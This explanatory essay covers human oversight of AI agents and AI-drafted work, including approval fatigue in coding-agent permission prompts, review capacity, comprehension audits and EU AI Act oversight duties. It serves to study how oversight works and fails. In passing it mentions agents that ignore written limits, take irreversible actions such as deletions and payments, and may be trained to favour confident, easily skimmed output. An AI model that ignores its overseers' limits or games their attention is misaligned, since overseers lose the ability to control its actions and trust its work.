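Organisations can deliberately keep some practice in people's work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulators if that was impractical. A law firm could have trainees draft some contracts before they see the AI's version, and have a senior lawyer correct both. This takes up time that AI was meant to save. Bainbridge also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

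The practice also has to be varied. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots whose airline refresher training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the failures in the experiment no better than pilots whose training didn't. The researchers suspect the training covered only a few familiar failures.

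## How does oversight change when AI agents do long tasks?

A reviewer can read all of an AI-drafted contract before it takes effect. An AI agent that works for hours takes many steps, and some of them, such as deleting a file, sending an email or making a payment, have immediate effects. An early mistake can also ruin the later work. If an agent misunderstands which customers a company wants to contact, it may build a mailing list of the wrong people, even if it does every later step correctly. The person in charge therefore has to decide when to check the agent's work as well as what to check for.

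Stopping an agent may not undo harm it has already done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, may not work when agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in a large sample of actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But at that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones, and the reviewer would need to catch them before they happened.

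### How much can one person review?

Suppose an agent produces a day's work, meaning eight hours of a skilled person's work, in one hour. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, each hour of output needs two hours of review. Over an eight-hour day the agent produces eight days' work, and a reviewer who does nothing else can check four. More generally, if checking takes a fraction $r$ of the time needed to do the work,

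$$\text{days of work checked per day} \le \frac{1}{r}.$$

With $r = 1/4$, the limit is four days' work, however fast the agent becomes. Corrections lower it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe developers who felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. One full rereading doubles $r$ and cuts the limit to two days' work.

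Some real projects far exceed this limit. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI to move Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, into the programming language Rust. The program had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Just reading that much code, at an assumed 400 lines an hour, would take more than 33 working weeks.

A reviewer who can't read all of an agent's output can read a sample, but someone who catches 44% of the errors in what they read will catch only 22% of all errors by reading a random half. The alternatives are to slow the agent down or find quicker checks.

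### When to interrupt

Checking in on a working agent takes time, but leaving it alone risks hours of work in the wrong direction. Suppose each check takes $c$ hours and reveals any wrong turn, the agent goes wrong $\lambda$ times an hour on average, and an hour of wasted agent work costs as much as an hour of the person's time. With a check every $T$ hours, a wrong turn goes unnoticed for about $T/2$ hours, so the hourly cost and the best interval are roughly

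$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda T}{2}, \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}.$$

If a check takes six minutes and the agent goes wrong once every five hours, the person should check its work about once an hour. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best interval between checks only doubles. This calculation doesn't cover irreversible actions, which the person needs to check beforehand.

In practice, people seem to check less by schedule and more by feel. Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, show that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

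Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but someone who no longer sees approval requests can object only by interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean more vigilance. The data also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. In addition, people who are comfortable with agents may be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

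The agent also decides when to involve the person. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Stopping to ask helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in 2025 and found that they rarely watched their agents work. The developers put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result. They may have seen little need to watch because they gave agents fairly small tasks. When they did notice a problem midway, redirecting the agent often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

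Even when they reviewed the agent's work, they relied on shortcuts. Many assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, that code was correct if it passed its tests, or that a quick skim would reveal any problem. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews don't establish how common these habits are.

### Why approval becomes routine

Coding agents have usually asked permission before actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

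But people miss more errors when errors are rare, as in the luggage experiment. Someone who handles 100 requests a day would see a dangerous one about once every two working weeks. Refusing a request also delays the reviewer's own work, so approving becomes a habit. Researchers call this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one in a permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

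An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, so human review would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The comparison also leaves out false alarms by both people and the automated check. Still, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

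People reject larger decisions more often. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of them probably changed their minds rather than found a mistake in the plan, but a plan at least gives people something worth thinking about.

Reviewers also seem to approve AI agents' work more readily as months pass. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines were about a fifth less frequent in the last tenth of reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

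Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because people who trusted agents more for good reasons would still inspect the code just as closely. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers did not directly measure whether the code improved, and they acknowledge that better code could account for the rise.

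### Code that looks fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured what reviewers miss when the researchers know which code is wrong. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One noticed after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then had 36 programmers complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks provided. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. When they failed to fix one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

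| How far participants got | Tasks (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check.)

Most people checked the agent's work in some way, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code to total a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

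A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is at most a hint, because the second figure comes from six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

### Does agent design make oversight worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that problems like these come partly from how companies design agents. The user has to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's actions, following its plan and anticipating harm. The agent produces information faster than anyone can absorb it, and asks for approval when its process requires it, whether or not the user is ready to judge. Like Bainbridge, they also warn that people lose skills they no longer practise, and they argue that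 overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and developers train later versions of the agent on those approvals, training will favour output with those qualities.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of support. They want developers and employers to combine them, since none is likely to be enough alone.

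| Kind of support | Example | Related evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | People record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Mixed results with ordinary AI advice |
| Decision design | The agent groups related changes into one review | Users reject far more plans than single actions |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The employer plants known errors to see whether people catch them | Students who had seen an aid fail in training overlooked fewer of its next failures |
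| Training | People regularly do the work without AI | Skills fade without practice |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session |
| Role design | Reviewers don't benefit from approving the output | Accountability helped in some experiments but not others |

Planted errors seem especially useful because they directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. They also make errors less rare, which may keep reviewers looking. However, the paper warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge their performance.

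The paper brings together existing research but doesn't test its ideas as a whole. Its claim about lasting damage is less certain than the slogan implies, since the best evidence of lost skill comes from people who used AI to do or learn a task, not from people who oversaw AI. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis. The case for changing how agents ask for approval is stronger because it doesn't depend on lasting damage. The testers were already missing most dangerous commands early in a session.

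One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users gives this some support. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but no display can make a reviewer less tired or give them knowledge they lack.

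### Should people still read the code?

Some developers would rather stop reviewing code line by line than train people to do it better. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes starting from the rule "I will not read a line of this code". Automatic rules block common faults, several AI models with different information review each change, and agents fix the problems the models find. Martin still writes the requirements and tests the finished program as a user would.

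For a service that reports live American football scores, for example, Martin would check whether the scores match the game and arrive quickly, and whether any passwords leak. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar move towards evidence that agents can supply, such as test results and screenshots. A team at OpenAI built a product in which agents wrote every line of code, including the tests. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time. *Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that such a system should direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it.

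*Looks Fine to Me* gives this view some support. Checks aimed at a particular requirement exposed nearly all the silent defects that participants fixed, and the refund error was easy to expose without reading any code. But the experiment also shows the danger of relying on passing tests. Somebody has to think of testing a refund, and Martin doesn't read the tests either. As with proof checking, the hardest judgement is then about what the work is supposed to do.

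Some faults, such as a security hole or a design that will be hard to change, also don't show up when someone tries the program. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, one developer reported reading every line because coworkers relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Martin admits that review was also how teams learned about their own software, and that his method accepts some extra bugs and downtime in return for speed. That trade may make sense for football scores, but it would be a poor one for a hospital's dosing software.

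### Comprehension audits

If nobody reads all the work, an organisation can at least test whether anyone understands it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes such tests for companies developing the most advanced AI, where AI already writes most new code.

Auditors would select a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, even if agents produced it over hundreds of runs. They would choose some contributions at random and others because they were important or showed signs of weak review. The people responsible would then be called at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, where they would explain the work without AI answering for them. They would need to understand its design, code and development thoroughly, and its results well. They wouldn't have to explain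 what nobody in the field understands, such as why a model behaves as it does.

The audit grades the team, so each important part needs only one member who can explain it. A team with a gap in a minor area passes conditionally and gets a deadline to fix it. A team with a serious gap fails, and the company must pause any release that depends on the work until auditors confirm that the team understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly would have its authority to release anything suspended and would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals wouldn't face discipline.

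If a share $f$ of contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 25\%$, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one gap. With $f = 5\%$, the same chance requires 90. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every gap. If they recognised only 70%, the first case would require 24 audits instead of 17.

Bodkin and colleagues support their case with data from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers may have been doing as much as before, but across far more code. Regular contributors' median output of code rose by 183%, which alone would have cut the rate to about 35% if the number of comments had stayed the same.

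Nobody has yet piloted the audits, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors would need as much expertise as the people they examine, and some might depend on those people's employer for income or access. A pass also wouldn't mean that the work is right, since a team can fully understand its own design even if the design is bad. But audits would reveal when the people approving the work don't know what it does, which counting approvals cannot do.

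### What can a generalist supervise?

Suppose a museum's membership manager, who isn't a programmer, has an agent move 20,000 membership records to a new system. She can set the goal that nobody loses a membership they have paid for, forbid the agent to email members or delete the old records, and look up 20 members whose history she knows. She may be more likely than a programmer to notice that the agent has marked lifetime members as expired.

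She probably can't tell whether the new system exposes members' addresses or whether the backup would work. She also needs a specialist to help enforce her limits. Agents sometimes ignore written instructions, as one developer in the interviews complained, so the specialist should remove the agent's ability to delete records instead of just telling it not to.

Setting goals can also require specialist knowledge. Experienced developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they think about security, speed and ease of maintenance even when nobody mentions them. Someone outside the field may leave these requirements out of both the instructions and the final test.

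Some interruptions need little expertise. In 17% of interruptions of Claude Code, people stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a generalist can often notice. But 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and many of those would have required knowledge of the work.

Experience with agents doesn't seem to replace that knowledge. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Yet people often rely most on an agent in the areas they know least about. One developer in the interviews had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month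 earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

An organisation could use an agent's permissions to enforce the regular checkpoints recommended for consultants who work with AI. For example, it can decide beforehand that the agent must stop for a specialist's review before changing payments, personal data or a live system.

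## What do laws and organisations ask of overseers?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require employers that use AI to rank job applicants to put competent people in charge of the system. Most of the Act's rules on oversight concern high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, and AI with a safety function in products such as medical devices. In the Act's terms, a provider develops a system and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

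In July 2026 lawmakers rewrote one of the three main provisions and postponed the other two, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of their staff | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
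| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent people | As for Article 14 |

Even then, these duties will not apply to some systems. If a hiring tool is on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design, and employers can keep buying the same model until then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

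### What counts as competence?

According to the European Commission's web page *Article 14*, which gives the current wording, a system must allow its overseers to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. It must also allow them to override its output and stop it safely. These requirements cover much of epistemic access and causal power, two of the four conditions for effective oversight.

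The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Skitka's second experiment showed that awareness helps a little, but a provider could meet this requirement by explaining automation bias well, without reducing it much.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but doesn't define any of these terms. A hospital could assign oversight of a diagnostic system to a technician who knows how the software fails but can't read a scan, or to a radiologist who reads scans well but knows little about the software. The text doesn't make clear whether either would count as competent, or whether the hospital needs both.

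The Act's preamble includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" in competence but does not mention knowledge of the subject. Organisations that tested only for AI literacy would often choose the wrong people. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who knew Python better fixed more of the hidden defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. It is better to read competence as depending on the overseer's task. Somebody who decides when to override a diagnosis needs enough medicine to recognise a wrong one, but somebody who checks whether a system has skipped half the applicants may not need to know much about hiring.

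The Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, and these guidelines could settle the question. They would also be a good place to address workload, since neither article limits how many cases an overseer can be required to review in an hour.

The change to Article 4 probably matters less for reviewing. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden, especially on smaller companies. There was little evidence anyway that general AI literacy helps people catch errors, and the stricter duty in Article 26 is delayed but otherwise unchanged.

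### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Some of the policies restricted fully automated decisions, while others left the final decision to an official or tried to make the official's involvement meaningful. Green found that the policies assumed people could catch an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggested that people could not do so reliably.

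He then argued that ineffective oversight can legitimise a bad system. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly flags many claimants for fraud. Critics object, and the agency replies that a caseworker makes every final decision. The agency then adopts software it could not have defended without that reply, and if the caseworker approves a wrong accusation, both the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

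The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair. But federal investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew in its test vehicles from two people to one before the crash.

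The AI Act avoids some of the problems Green criticises. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk rules, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The Act also treats oversight as one safeguard among several, used particularly for risks that remain after the others are applied. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on providers and deployers rather than on the individual overseer, although an employer can still blame an employee.

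The teachers who reviewed AI scores in the experiment by Dong and colleagues caught only 44% of the planted errors, but this is still some evidence that oversight can work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore overstates the case against human oversight by claiming that there is "no evidence that it actually works". The economist Johannes Walter makes a more defensible complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, where he says that too many people see oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking over it.

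Green would replace the assumption that oversight works with a two-stage process. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One difficulty with Green's proposal is that the existing process may be just as untested. If caseworkers without software wrongly accuse even more people, a long wait for evidence also does harm. This is a reason to compare the two processes, which Green's first stage would encourage. Evidence also goes out of date when the developer updates the system, so an agency would have to repeat its tests. A private company has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, but it could still test its reviewers before relying on them. Measuring how many errors overseers catch seems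 to be the most important part of Green's proposal that the Act leaves out, since Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to do it.

### Dividing the work

Organisations have to decide which outputs get the most attention. Suppose a firm produces 1,000 AI-drafted documents a week, of which 2% contain a serious error. An error costs £100 in 950 of the documents and £20,000 in the other 50. Without review, the expected loss is £1,900 from the routine documents and £20,000 from the important ones, so 5% of the documents account for 91% of the loss. If the firm spread 40 hours of review evenly, each document would get 2.4 minutes. It could instead spend half an hour on each important document and use the other 15 hours to check a random sample of the rest.

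The sample matters because somebody has to sort the documents first and may sort them wrongly. For example, a letter that looks routine can contain a legal deadline. Article 14 also calls for oversight proportionate to the risk, but there is little direct evidence on how well organisations sort their work.

The evidence for keeping specialists on call is also mostly indirect. Sack and colleagues recommended it for consultants who use AI, but did not test it. Specialists' time is also limited. If generalists refer 10% of those 1,000 documents and each takes a specialist 20 minutes, the referrals take 33 hours a week. Generalists will have to wait if the specialist has a backlog, which gives them a reason not to ask.

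#### A second reviewer

The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The exception could therefore cover some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

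How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two miss different errors. Suppose each catches 44% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, and the organisation holds back anything that either of them flags. If they err independently, together they catch

$$1 - (1-0.44)^2 \approx 69\%$$

of the errors, and false alarms rise to 19%. Now suppose that half of the errors are fairly easy to see, so that each reviewer catches 88% of those, while the other half require knowledge that neither has. Each reviewer still catches 44% overall, but together they catch only 49%. A second generalist would add little here, and a specialist could add a great deal.

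Research on face matching provides some evidence that combining independent judgements improves accuracy. P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues reported in 2018 that averaging the ratings of several forensic face examiners made them more accurate, and that combining one examiner with the best algorithm did better than combining two examiners. Having two people work together may not help, since the pairs in Skitka's experiment followed about as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Those pairs weren't independent, because they shared an aid and could see each other's responses.

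Two independent reviewers also make it possible to estimate how many errors both have missed. Software engineers have borrowed a method for this from ecologists, who use it to count animals. If the first reviewer finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose a text has 100 errors and two independent reviewers each find 44. About 19 errors will be on both lists, and the formula will estimate a total of roughly 100. If neither reviewer can see half of the errors but each still finds 44, about 39 will be on both lists. The formula will then estimate only 50, because it can't account for errors that neither reviewer is able to find.

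#### Planted errors

Planting errors can reveal which kinds reviewers all tend to miss, but only if whoever plants them knows more than the reviewers do. Airports already use this technique. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, records whether the screener reports them, and then tells the screener that the item was artificial.

The idea has some experimental support. In a 2007 study of luggage searches, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback. People then missed fewer targets when these became rare again. The practice made them more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one, so an organisation that copies it should also expect more false alarms.

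Measuring one person's catch rate this way is slow. If a reviewer checks 50 outputs a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, they will take 100 working days to see 50 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 22 of those has a measured rate of 44%, but the true rate could easily be between 31% and 58%. Pooling results across a team is faster, but it measures the team's overall rate rather than any one person's. The organisation also has to remove every planted error before the work goes out.

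### Explaining a paper on camera

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying out a test of whether people understand work that AI may have produced for them. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the 2027 conference write that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. They worry about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

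Each submission therefore needs a video in which at least one author explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and the video can't supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

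The organisers also limited each author to five submissions, made papers public and ended anonymous submission, partly because they want authors to take responsibility for their work. Both authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

The video is a weaker test than the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, because nobody can interrupt with a question and an author could memorise a script that an AI wrote. A proof can also be wrong even if the talk is clear, and an author with poor English or little experience of speaking might understand the work well but present it badly. Still, talking about a proof for 25 minutes without understanding it is harder than adding one's name to it, so the requirement may discourage some people from submitting proofs they don't understand.

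Watching takes time as well. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. At 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take almost 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. If three members watched each video, that would rise to 21 hours per member. It is too early to judge the experiment, because authors will learn the decisions in February 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*. Even then, the organisers will find it hard to separate the effect of the videos from that of the other rules.

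### How long does checking take?

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey by Glean, which sells AI search and assistants to businesses. Glean's *AI has arrived at work. The organizational impact hasn't* reports that workers save 11 hours a week through AI and spend 6.4 hours on "botsitting". The survey covered 6,000 full-time workers who mostly use computers or other digital tools, according to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*.

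The 6.4 hours of botsitting include giving the AI missing context, rerunning prompts, debugging and cleaning up wrong answers, as well as checking. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much time workers spend on checking alone.

It is also unclear how the two figures fit together. Glean presents botsitting as using up more than half of the time saved, which would leave 4.6 hours. But some people may already have subtracted correction time when they estimated their savings. Glean also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), attributes the reduced gains to a lack of context, which Glean's products are designed to supply.

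People can be badly wrong about such estimates. In 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. In the screen recordings METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they could use AI. The AI tools they used are now long out of date, so neither the slowdown nor the 9% describes current work, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys.

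Even an accurate count of the hours a team spends checking would be hard to interpret. A low count could reflect a reliable system or a team that has stopped looking for errors.
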